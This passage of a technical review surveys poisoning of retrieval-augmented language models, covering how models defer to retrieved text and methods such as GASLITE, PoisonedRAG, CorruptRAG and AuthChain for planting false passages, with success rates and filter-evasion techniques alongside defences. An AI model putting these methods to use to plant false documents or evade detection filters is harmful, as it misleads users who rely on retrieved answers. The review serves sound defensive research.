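Developers also train and test models for faithfulness, meaning agreement with the retrieved text. Factuality, by contrast, means agreement with the world. *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) defines both terms and states a theorem that faithful answers are necessarily factual. In simplified form, the reasoning is

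if K ⊆ W and K entails y, then W entails y

where K is the set of retrieved statements, W is the set of true statements and y is the answer. The theorem depends on K ⊆ W, the assumption that everything retrieved is true. One poisoned chunk is enough to break it.

Several benchmarks use false text because, if the text is true, a tester can't tell whether the model took the answer from the passage or from its training. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), the answer that counts as grounded is always false. If the passage implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model that answers "Paris" fails. *Context-DPO* (2024) trains models to follow their context and tests them on passages with planted falsehoods. *GRACE* (2026) checks each step of a model's reasoning and counts any contradiction of the supplied passage as an error. These are reasonable ways to test reading, but a model that corrected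 a poisoned document would score lower on all of them.

Training a model to accept false passages has also improved its accuracy on true ones. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to a model's training data and marked the swapped answers as correct. On familiar test questions, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a set of news questions.

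It is unclear how much of a commercial model's reliance on retrieved text comes from training like this. Yang, Ma and Du cite a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues which found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can make it rely less on its context. Models also don't follow false text quite as closely as true text. When *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) swapped false names into Wikipedia passages, the answers of six models drew on the passages somewhat less than before.

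Some recent work rewards a model for noticing problems in the text it is given. FaithEval, which *Thomson* (2026) uses to evaluate its model, includes 1,500 items in which documents contradict each other and the model has to report the conflict. A benchmark in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) measures both whether a model accepts corrections and whether it resists errors. The paper also criticises earlier methods that amplify the difference between a model's word probabilities with and without the context, because they assume that the context is always more reliable. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) labels each claim in an answer by its source and, separately, by whether it is correct. This exposes answers that are faithful to the context but false, which a single faithfulness score would hide.

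### Origin, relevance and repetition

Even a model built to weigh its sources would have little information about where retrieved text came from. It reads the prompt as one sequence of tokens. Chat formats can mark text as the output of a search tool, but an approved manual and a stranger's upload often appear together in that output. A chunk may name its publisher, but whoever wrote the chunk could have made that up. The retriever's similarity score doesn't help, since it reflects only relevance.

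Relevance can also help the attacker. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for each side and calculated each paragraph's win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it. They then edited the paragraphs supporting "yes" and measured how the win rate changed.

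Adding scientific references to a paragraph or rewriting it in a neutral tone either made no difference to its win rate or reduced it. Adding an opening line that stated which question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs whose embeddings were closer to the question's tended to win more often. The wording that gets a chunk retrieved may therefore also make the model more likely to adopt the chunk's answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein told the models to use only the supplied text and left out web addresses and dates, so the models had little other information for choosing between paragraphs.

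Models do respond to information about sources when they have it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or organisation. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not use parametric knowledge to choose between the tables. Overall, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

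Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government's table. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. When two users were named as joint sources of a single table, the models still favoured the government's, so repeating the text mattered more than adding a source. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not restore the original preference. Overlapping chunks from a single upload could create this kind of repetition, but Schuster, Gautam and Markert repeated whole tables and did not test overlaps.

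The order of passages can also affect which one a model favours. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured earlier evidence. If a prompt lists chunks by search rank, a planted chunk that ranks first may gain a second advantage from its position. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT also leaned towards the first passage, but PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model leaned towards the last.

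### Inside the model

Interpretability researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle conflicts between remembered answers and answers in the prompt. Most of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored each head's influence on each kind of answer and labeled the top 5% on the two measures "memory heads" and "context heads", respectively. The paper locates the conflict at the point where the two groups' outputs combine.

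This suggested a simple remedy, which was to turn down the context heads whenever the documents were suspect. Later work found the division less stable. *Memory vs. Context?* summarises a 2025 study in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, so adjusting a single head may not reliably steer a model either way. The effects of adjusting several heads also don't simply add up. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that discards heads with inconsistent effects and rescales the output H of the remaining ones:

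H ← H + βH

A positive β strengthens a head and a negative one weakens it. The operator still has to decide which source to favour before choosing β.

Following the context seems to be partly separate from remembering facts. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports an experiment that scrambled one component of the internal state of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scrambling it in layers 20 to 23 reduced the model's preference for the answer in the prompt from 88% to 37% on passages with swapped names. Its scores on three sets of questions without documents fell by at most one percentage point. On a second set of conflicting passages, though, the preference fell only from 98% to 85%. The effect differed greatly between these two ways of writing false text, and an attacker can choose how to write it.

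Yang and colleagues also found signs of "latent awareness" of conflicts, meaning that a model's internal state can reflect a contradiction even when the model fails to resolve it. A monitor might be able to use that signal to warn that two documents disagree, but the signal would not show which one is right. A false document that no other document contradicts might produce no signal.

### Obeying an instruction and believing a claim

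Suppose a shop accepts laptop returns for 30 days, and an attacker uploads a file with an instruction for the shop's support assistant to approve every refund. The model can reject this instruction without knowing anything about refunds, because the attacker has no authority to give it. If the file instead gives the return period as 90 days, it contains no instruction to reject, and a customer who asks about the return period wants the assistant to use what it finds. The assistant can follow every rule about whom to obey and still give the wrong answer.

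*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes training that makes a model favour instructions from more privileged sources when instructions conflict. Text from tools, including uploaded and retrieved documents, ranks near the bottom. Training on examples of these conflicts made models much more robust than describing the ranking in a system message did. This addresses the order to approve every refund, but the ranking does not establish which source's facts are correct.

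*IH-Benchmark* (2026) similarly distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority to govern that task. A system can give a permission checker the power to block an action, but text in a document does not gain that power by being presented as an official decision. This distinction protects the system's rules from forged authority, but it doesn't help a model decide whether a return period in an ordinary policy file is accurate.

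*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models sometimes give tool output too much authority because tools are usually right in their training examples. The top search results or the output of a program are often more reliable than the user or the model's memory. Developers therefore want a model to rely on a search tool for facts but give little weight to instructions in its results. The paper suggests marking different kinds of trust separately.

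A defensive prompt in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tells the model not to perform actions requested only in tool output and to consider where information came from. If a contradiction remains, the model should rely on its own knowledge and judgment. That may work for a false claim about a capital city, but the model has no knowledge of a private return policy.

False claims can also cause harmful actions. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier using the account number on file, someone who changes that number can redirect the payment without giving the agent any instruction.

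### The case for deference

Retrieval can update or extend a model's knowledge only if the model bases its answers on the retrieved documents. A model that used what it learned in training instead of a new price list would keep quoting old prices. It also could not answer questions about a firm's internal rules if it ignored all documents.

A model's memory is also a poor alternative to retrieved text on many public questions. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with an accurate one. Across all six subjects, accurate documents raised its score from 46.7% to 94.1%. Even a model that has learned a newer fact may not use it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open-weight models sometimes gave an outdated answer although the right prompt could draw out the current one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt fixed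 61% to 81% of these cases.

Models can also defer too little to the text they are given. *CL-bench* (2026) found that leading models still neglect or misapply information in their context. Training them to be more suspicious of documents could make this worse.

A rough calculation with GPT-4o's scores from *ClashEval* shows how many documents can be false before a model does better by relying on memory. Suppose a share p of the documents is false, and a model that follows a false document always gets the answer wrong. Following the documents then gives an accuracy of 0.941(1 − p), compared with 0.467 from memory alone, so it is more accurate as long as fewer than about half of the documents are false. For the news questions, it remains more accurate until about 91% are false.

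Poisoning, however, concentrates errors. An attacker may care about only one question, and the documents retrieved for it can all be false even when almost all of the corpus is accurate. Deferring to retrieved text can therefore be the best general policy and still produce the attacker's chosen answer every time.

A model can do better by choosing case by case between its own answer and the document's, if it knows something about the subject. Wu, Wu and Zou compared the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the different ranges of the two scores, and kept the answer with the higher adjusted score. Accuracy on the conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. The share of all conflicts in which GPT-4o wrongly followed the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the share in which it rejected a correct document in favor of its own wrong answer rose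 from 2.1% to 8.5%.

For private facts, a model may have nothing to check the retrieved text against. If one policy file gives the return period as 30 days and another gives it as 90, the model cannot tell from the wording which is current. The conflicting sales reports in ConfusedPilot, an attack on a workplace assistant, raise the same problem. A model could at least report the disagreement, but Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that most of the 13 models they tested seldom chose "Can't be answered", even though nothing in the prompt could settle the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that telling small models to abstain did not work when the documents contained fluent false answers.

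If the system retrieves only the false policy file, the model has no disagreement to report. It would receive the same text if the change from 30 to 90 days were genuine. Defences that combine answers from several documents cannot help, because they need some of the retrieved documents to be accurate. A record of who uploaded and approved the file might show whether the change is genuine.

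## Passages written to match many queries, 2023 to 2025

A false refund policy can mislead a model only if it reaches the top k for users' questions, and the uploader never sees the exact wording of those questions. The semantic collisions of 2020 each targeted one known text and competed with at most a thousand others. A real corpus can hold millions of passages, and its users ask for the same fact in many ways.

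Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to write a few passages that a retriever would return for a large share of queries, including ones the attacker had not seen. They changed only the corpus, and counted a query as a hit if at least one planted passage reached the top 20 results. This measures retrieval, not whether a language model would repeat the passage, and most of the passages were strings of unrelated words that contained no claim.

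### Aiming at the average query

The attacker starts with a sample of queries Q and looks for the passage a that maximises

(1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(a)

where E gives a text's embedding and the sum runs over the sample. The average of these dot products equals the dot product with the average query, so the attacker can compute that average once:

m = (1/|Q|) Σ E(q), and the objective becomes m · E(a)

Ben-Tov and Sharif derived this shorter form in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024). It reduces a problem about thousands of queries to a search for text whose embedding is near a single target vector. If the retriever scales every embedding to length 1, then m · E(a) = |m| cos θ, where θ is the angle between m and the passage's embedding. The attacker can't change |m|, so the best possible passage has θ = 0, with its embedding pointing in the same direction as the mean.

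If two queries have embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their mean is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.894. The best passage embedding points in the same direction, at about (0.894, 0.447), and has a cosine of 0.894 with each query. If the queries are instead at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best passage has a cosine of only 0.707 with each. The best possible average cosine is always the length of the mean, |m|, which shrinks as the queries spread out. A single passage aimed at every topic will therefore match most queries poorly and rank below legitimate passages.

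Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the sample queries into clusters with k-means, which groups each point with its nearest centre, and writing one passage per cluster.

Average similarity is only a proxy for the number of hits. To get a hit, a passage must beat the lowest score in the honest top k for that query, and an attacker who can't read the corpus doesn't know that score. Ben-Tov and Sharif proved that even with those scores, choosing the best set of target vectors is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In their experiments, hits rose with average similarity, and k-means usually matched or beat the alternatives.

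### How many passages it took

To find the words, Zhong and colleagues used HotFlip, the gradient method for swapping tokens. They began with a random passage from the corpus and made 5,000 attempts to improve it. Each attempt picked one position, used the gradient to shortlist 100 replacement tokens, and measured the real effect of each on a batch of queries. The finished passages were 50 tokens long. They attacked a Natural Questions corpus of 2.7 million passages and MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. This table gives the share of held-out queries with a planted passage in the top 20:

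| Retriever | Natural Questions, 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Contriever trained further on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 34.9% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

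With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, the attack hit at least half of the Natural Questions test queries on each of these retrievers.

The passages also worked in other fields. Zhong and colleagues wrote 50 passages from Natural Questions queries and put them into unrelated collections. The passages were retrieved for 94.1% of questions about finance and 97.2% of questions from the Quora forum, but only 69.6% of queries in a collection of debate arguments. These figures are all for Contriever, which later proved unusually easy to attack.

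Contriever scores passages by dot product, which favors long embedding vectors, and the planted passages had very long ones. When Zhong and colleagues capped vector length, hits on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. Most of the passages' apparent ability to match many queries therefore depended on vector length. Zhong and colleagues did not write new passages to suit the cap, so the test doesn't show how well the cap would work against an attacker who knew about it.

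The attack also never succeeded against BM25, a standard keyword search. Against ColBERT, which keeps several vectors per passage, 50 longer passages hit only 20.1% of queries. Passages written for one retriever almost never worked on another. Adding a message also weakened the attack. Ten passages hit 98.1% of queries on Contriever, but 59.6% when each passage had to open with a fixed conspiracy slogan.

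### The exact query, the topic, or nothing

Ben-Tov and Sharif built a stronger search, GASLITE, and used it to measure how much the attacker needs to know about the queries. HotFlip optimises tokens, but the attacker uploads text, which the system may split into different tokens. GASLITE therefore discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. It also averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the passage and makes several swaps for each gradient. In a test on one topic and one retriever, the full method succeeded on 84.6% of queries. Removing only the token check reduced this to 74.4%, and removing only the averaging reduced it to 71.2%.

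Each passage opened with the attacker's statement, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The corpus was MS MARCO, and a passage had to reach the top 10 to count. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three kinds of attacker:

- One knew the exact query and wrote one passage for it.
- One knew the topic, such as vaccines, mortgages or Harry Potter. This attacker saw half of the dataset's queries on that topic, and the test used the other half.
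- One knew almost nothing about the target queries. This attacker had 25,000 queries on all sorts of subjects, and the test used about 7,000 others.

| Retriever | Similarity | Exact query, 1 passage | Topic, 1 passage | Topic, 10 passages | Almost nothing, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 100% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
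| ANCE | Dot product | 100% | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 100% | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 100% | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 100% | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 100% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 100% | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 100% | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

When the attacker knew the exact query, a passage optimised with GASLITE ranked first every time. The attacker's statement alone never reached the top 10, but adding a copy of the query, without GASLITE, got it there for between 31% and 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. When the attacker knew only the topic, copying sample queries was almost useless except on Contriever. Ten GASLITE passages among 8.8 million still reached the top 10 for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers.

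The table understates how much an attacker's knowledge matters, because the less informed attackers also planted more passages. When an attacker planted a single passage aimed at no particular topic, the hit rate was zero on most retrievers. Even the attacker in the last column had thousands of genuine queries to learn from. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* argues that real attackers often have no such queries, especially where a service protects its users' privacy, and adapts the method to learn from passages instead.

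Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect topic attack by placing vectors exactly at the cluster means, without finding text for them. GASLITE achieved most of the hits that the simulation produced, so better wording would not have helped the attacker much. An attacker using this approach would gain more from planting extra passages.

Knowing a topic is easy for an attacker, who can guess the sort of thing people ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif had a language model write 150 questions from people shopping for a phone, and used half of them to optimise advertisements for an invented brand. Ten plain copies of the advertisement hit none of the other questions, while ten optimised versions hit 76.2%. By comparison, the roughly 115,000 passages mentioning Apple's phones and software hit 75.0%.

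The researchers also inserted the ten passages they had written for Harry Potter queries, unchanged, into the novels in Open WebUI, a popular chat program with document search. The program split the books into chunks in its own way, often joining a planted passage to ordinary text. A planted passage still reached the top three results for 65% of 20 new questions, compared with 5% for the attacker's statement alone.

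### Why some retrievers resist better

In the topic test with ten passages, the hit rate ranged from 26.5% to 100%. Ben-Tov and Sharif link part of this difference to the similarity measure, since dot-product retrievers let an attacker gain from embeddings with large norms. But Arctic and E5, which use cosine similarity, were easier to attack than ANCE and mMPNet, which do not use it.

Among the models that use cosine similarity, the shape of the embedding space seems to affect how easy they are to attack. E5's embeddings crowd into one region, so even unrelated texts have high similarity. MiniLM spreads its embeddings more evenly, so an attacker needs more passages to cover the same range of queries. This is a correlation across a handful of models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the cause open.

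They also attacked three models with newer designs, including Qwen3-Embedding. When they knew the exact query, GASLITE reached the top 10 every time. When they knew only the topic, Qwen3-Embedding was about as vulnerable as the average older model. HotFlip did much worse against Qwen3 in the tests described earlier. That could be because HotFlip is a weaker search method, because those questions were not limited to one topic and so were harder to target, or both.

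GASLITE needs the retriever's weights. The attack on OpenAI's embedding model in *TROPT* did not need them, though it used the same averaged target and Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter queries. An attacker can compute the average from the embeddings the service returns, but must still find text that matches it.

### Turning a target vector back into text

Vec2Text, a method that Morris and colleagues published in 2023, reconstructs a text from its embedding. It began as a warning about privacy, because it showed that someone who steals a database of embeddings may be able to read the documents behind them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes the method as using two models with 220 million parameters each. The first produces an initial guess at the text, which the system embeds. The second receives the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between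 the two embeddings, and writes a better version. The system embeds each new version and repeats the correction until the similarity to the target stops improving. It uses no gradients from the embedding model.

In *Does Vec2Text Pose a New Corpus Poisoning Threat?*, Zhuang, Koopman and Zuccon (2024) describe an attack that involves choosing a vector that would rank well and using Vec2Text to generate a passage from it. They argue that this is in theory far more dangerous than earlier methods, because it doesn't need the retriever's weights and can produce many passages efficiently. From their experiments, they conclude only that it can pose a serious threat "under certain conditions".

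The method has two drawbacks for an attacker. First, *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) notes that the attacker has to train the Vec2Text models for the particular embedding model. This takes many texts paired with their embeddings. Second, the method tries to recover whatever text would produce the vector, so a vector averaged from questions about refunds should yield text resembling those questions, without the attacker's false claim. Ben-Tov and Sharif say an attacker needs *controlled* inversion, in which part of the text stays fixed. They suggest that progress on inversion could make attacks like theirs more efficient.

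### Why adding a false claim barely disturbs the match

An attacker who knows the question can simply paste it in front of the planted text. Xian, Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical question answering in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024). They tested 225 combinations of three corpora of up to 2 million passages, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text. The planted text included invented personal details, invented diagnoses and false statements about unrelated subjects.

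The planted document reached the top two for between 58% and 100% of questions, depending on the combination. Overall, the rate varied little with the kind of planted text but a great deal with the set of questions. It was never below 95% on long exam questions describing a patient, which averaged 177 tokens. On short research questions, which averaged 17 tokens, it was around 60% with Contriever.

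Xian and colleagues suggest that the added text has less influence on the combined text when the question is longer. That fits these two sets, but they offer it to explain the high rates on a third, PubMedQA, where they count an average of only 24 tokens per question, so length is probably only part of the explanation.

Their geometric account begins with an observation about retrievers. If f(q) is the embedding of the question and p is the added text, the embedding of the two together is roughly

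f(q + p) ≈ f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

The added text moves the embedding sideways, at right angles to the question. The score of the planted document is then

f(q) · f(q + p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

which is almost the score the question would get against itself. Suppose the question is at (1, 0) and the added text moves the document to (1, 0.5). The dot product is still 1. Cosine similarity does fall, because the document's embedding is now longer, but only to 0.894.

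Honest documents lie much farther from the question than the planted document does. With Contriever, the five best honest passages lay at an average angle of about 70 degrees from the question, a cosine of roughly 0.34. To move the planted document that far away, the added text would have to shift its embedding by almost three times the length of the question's embedding, at right angles to it. This is because a passage that answers a question usually looks much less like the question than a copy of it does. The gap was narrower with MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, where the honest passages lay between 41 and 53 degrees from the question.

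Xian and colleagues tested on two retrievers whether adding text to a passage shifts its embedding roughly at right angles to the question's embedding. The average angle between the shift and the question was between 92 and 99 degrees, and the shift changed the score by less than 5%. The pattern was clearest when the added text had little to do with the question. These measurements don't prove that the pattern always holds or explain why training produces retrievers that behave this way.

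An attack that relies on copying the question might fail when the user words it differently. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions and reported only a slight decline. The decline was slight for the long exam questions, but on medical questions from MMLU, the average success rate across their retrievers and planted texts fell from 83% to 69%. Rephrasing still reduced success much less than knowing only the topic did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, although the corpora and retrievers were different.

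### Filters, and passages that read normally

Zhong and colleagues' passages were gibberish, and their perplexity under GPT-2 separated them almost perfectly from Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so fluent text scores low. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a perplexity filter lenient enough to keep every genuine passage still worked against ordinary GASLITE. When they added a penalty for high perplexity to the objective, the new passages kept most of their hits on E5 after filtering. Cutting the optimised part from 100 tokens to 10 also preserved most of the hits.

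A filter on embedding length worked better. When Ben-Tov and Sharif penalised long embeddings in their attack to evade it, their ten passages were retrieved for 9.6% of topic queries on Contriever-MS, down from nearly all. The filter has no equivalent for retrievers that use cosine similarity.

Text can have low perplexity and still make no sense to a reader. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) showed that GPT-4o could catch such text by rating its readability from 0 to 5, with a cutoff that 97% of MS MARCO documents pass. The researchers then built an attack that could also get past this filter. A language model proposes candidates for the next word, and the attack keeps those that score best on average similarity to a cluster of queries and on how strongly a small model favours "yes" when asked whether the text is readable. The attacker needs to obtain embeddings but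 doesn't need the retriever's weights, and generating each passage takes less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

The readability filter caught none of these passages but 81.8% of those from BEAST, an earlier method that aims only for low perplexity. A perplexity filter caught 13.3% of these passages and 40.0% of BEAST's.

Fluency filters don't stop an attacker who can guess the question, because the attacker's document is a normal question followed by normal prose. *Coverage Is Not Containment* found that such documents had the same perplexity as legitimate ones.

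Xian and colleagues proposed a check on the embeddings instead. The operator collects clean documents related to the questions that need protection, and computes their mean μ and their covariance Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. Each new document x then gets the score

s(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, with Σ adjusted slightly to keep the calculation stable. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean documents vary little. Planted documents stand out because they lie close to the question, where there are few clean documents. The check caught more than 95% of planted documents in almost all cases, including those from PoisonedRAG. A filter on embedding length caught fewer than half on the two retrievers other than Contriever.

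Xian and colleagues obtained these rates by setting a threshold that 5% of the clean reference documents would also fail. They did not test the check against documents written to evade it. Their clean documents came from textbooks, clinical articles and research abstracts, which seldom begin with a question. The check might also reject a legitimate FAQ page, because it has the same form as the planted documents.

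## Planting false documents in the corpus, 2024 to 2026

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the system gave the attacker's answer, whereas Zhong and colleagues counted only how often the retriever returned their passages. It was released as a preprint in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. Researchers commonly use it as a baseline for later attacks.

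### One text, two jobs

The attacker picks a question Q and a false answer R, and adds N texts about that question to the corpus. They can't read the corpus or query the system's language model. Over M target questions, they try to maximise

(1/M) Σ 1{ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ }

where D is the honest corpus, G is the set of planted texts and E gives the top k chunks. The term in braces counts 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the formula is simply the attack success rate.

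An attacker who can see neither D nor the model can't optimise this directly. Zou and colleagues instead set two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to rank in the top k for Q. The generation condition requires the model to answer R when the text is its only context. They reasoned that a text that works alone is more likely to work beside other passages.

The two conditions can conflict. A bare copy of the question would rank very highly but wouldn't contain an answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text P from two parts,

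P = S ⊕ I

where ⊕ joins them end to end, S gets the text retrieved and I supplies the false answer.

The attacker first makes I by asking a language model for a passage of about 30 words that supports R. They then check whether a model given only this passage answers with R, and try again if it doesn't. When GPT-4 wrote the passages, this took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average.

In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, S is just the question. A planted text about laptop returns would consist of the customer's likely question and a few sentences giving the period as 90 days. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights and looks for

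S = arg max sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S ⊕ I) )

where f_Q and f_T embed questions and texts. The search starts from the question and swaps tokens with HotFlip, which takes about 26 seconds per text.

### Five texts for five places

Zou and colleagues targeted 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA. The first two had corpora of the same size as in Zhong and colleagues' tests. HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, had a corpus of 5.2 million passages. By default, the system used Contriever to retrieve five passages and Google's PaLM 2 to answer, and the attacker planted five texts per question.

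The black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Its success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across eight language models, including GPT-4. Knowing the retriever's weights helped little, since the white-box rates ranged from 74% to 99% and were sometimes lower than the black-box ones. Zou and colleagues suspect that HotFlip's edits slightly change the text's meaning, and that the copied question may itself help elicit the false answer.

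They also planted each part by itself, five texts at a time:

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% | 6% | 2% |
| False passage only | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| Instruction to give the false answer, with the question in it | 62% | 93% | 71% |
| Question and false passage (black-box) | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| HotFlip text and false passage (white-box) | 97% | 94% | 90% |

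The retriever always found the copies of the question, but they hardly ever produced the chosen answer. On HotpotQA, the false passages worked just as well without the question because the retriever still found nearly all of them. On the other two datasets, it found fewer than half.

These success rates include questions that the system would have answered wrongly without an attack. PaLM 2 had answered 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so at least 67 of the 97 successes replaced a right answer. The scoring was also generous, because it counted any output that contained the target answer. When the researchers read the outputs themselves, GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In one case, GPT-4 said the attacker's chosen composer wrote *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe", a phrase from the planted text, and then named the real composer.

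An attacker who plants N texts can control at most N/k of a retrieval window of k texts, if N is no larger than k. Five planted texts can therefore fill a window of five, but only a tenth of a window of 50. With N fixed at five, the attack's success rate stayed high up to k = 5, then fell as genuine passages entered the prompt. At k = 50, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. With k fixed at five, the success rate rose until N reached five, then levelled off.

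Allowing the attacker five texts is generous. In the default black-box test, planted texts made up an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages on Natural Questions and all five on HotpotQA, so the model usually had no genuine passage to compare them with. Xie and colleagues had already found that false text was most effective in this situation. When Zou and colleagues varied the number of planted passages among the five, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 48% with one, 76% with two, 84% with three and 100% with five.

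In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check the top five passages for each of 50 Natural Questions queries in a corpus with no planted text. Most queries had fewer than three passages that supported the right answer, and only a few had four. Five planted texts would outnumber this evidence even if the window were large enough to hold all of it. But the attacker has to get all five accepted, and in the black-box version they all open with the same question. A filter for exact duplicates did not reduce the attack's success, because GPT-4 had worded each text differently, but a human moderator might notice the repeated question.

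The size of the corpus mattered much less. The black-box attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions when Zou and colleagues put the texts into a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million chunks. Rewording the user's question reduced success on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%. The attack did worse against an agent that wrote its own search queries, succeeding on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS MARCO. This may be partly because the planted texts did not copy those queries.

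Of 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, 0.3% retrieved a planted text and none received a different answer as a result. An operator who tested the assistant on a random sample of questions would probably see nothing wrong.

### One document per question

Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to one text per question and tested four GPT models on the same three datasets. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on between 52% and 83% of questions. The retriever still found the planted text at least 97% of the time, but the attack succeeded less often because the model now had four other passages to read.

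The CorruptRAG attack plants a text that tries to discredit honest passages retrieved alongside it. The text opens with the question, mentions the correct answer, describes it as an outdated claim that many sources repeat, and states that recent data support the attacker's answer. An honest passage that gives the correct answer may then look like one of the outdated sources. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions. The two versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, and retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but could usually get it by asking the assistant.

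A defence that added correct information to the prompt reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14%, but reduced that of CorruptRAG's first version only from 97% to 80%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a detector of planted instructions based on a language model. It flagged 95% of texts that told the model what to answer, but in the CorruptRAG test it flagged only 10% of the poisoned texts and 20% of the honest ones.

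Chang, Li and colleagues presented an attack called AuthChain in *One Shot Dominance* (EMNLP 2025). A language model identifies what a question asks for, the people or things it mentions and how they are related, then writes a passage that covers them all without copying the question. Another step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. On the full corpora, with one planted document per question, AuthChain succeeded on an average of 87.0% of questions from HotpotQA, 81.5% from MS MARCO and 77.8% from Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG, also with one text, averaged 59.5%, 44.8% and 56.2%.

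They also tested how much the claim of authority contributed. They chose 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents, and changed the answer in a genuine document about each. They made a second version of the false document with an endorsement and a date, and tested both versions alongside different numbers of correct documents. In this table, the first figure in each cell is the attack success rate for the plain false documents, and the second is the rate with the claim of authority:

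| Share of documents that were correct | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 37.6%, 71.7% | 41.1%, 55.4% | 17.9%, 55.5% |
| Two-thirds | 14.5%, 52.1% | 16.2%, 40.2% | 7.6%, 43.5% |
| Three-quarters | 7.6%, 47.0% | 16.8%, 42.9% | 2.5%, 46.1% |

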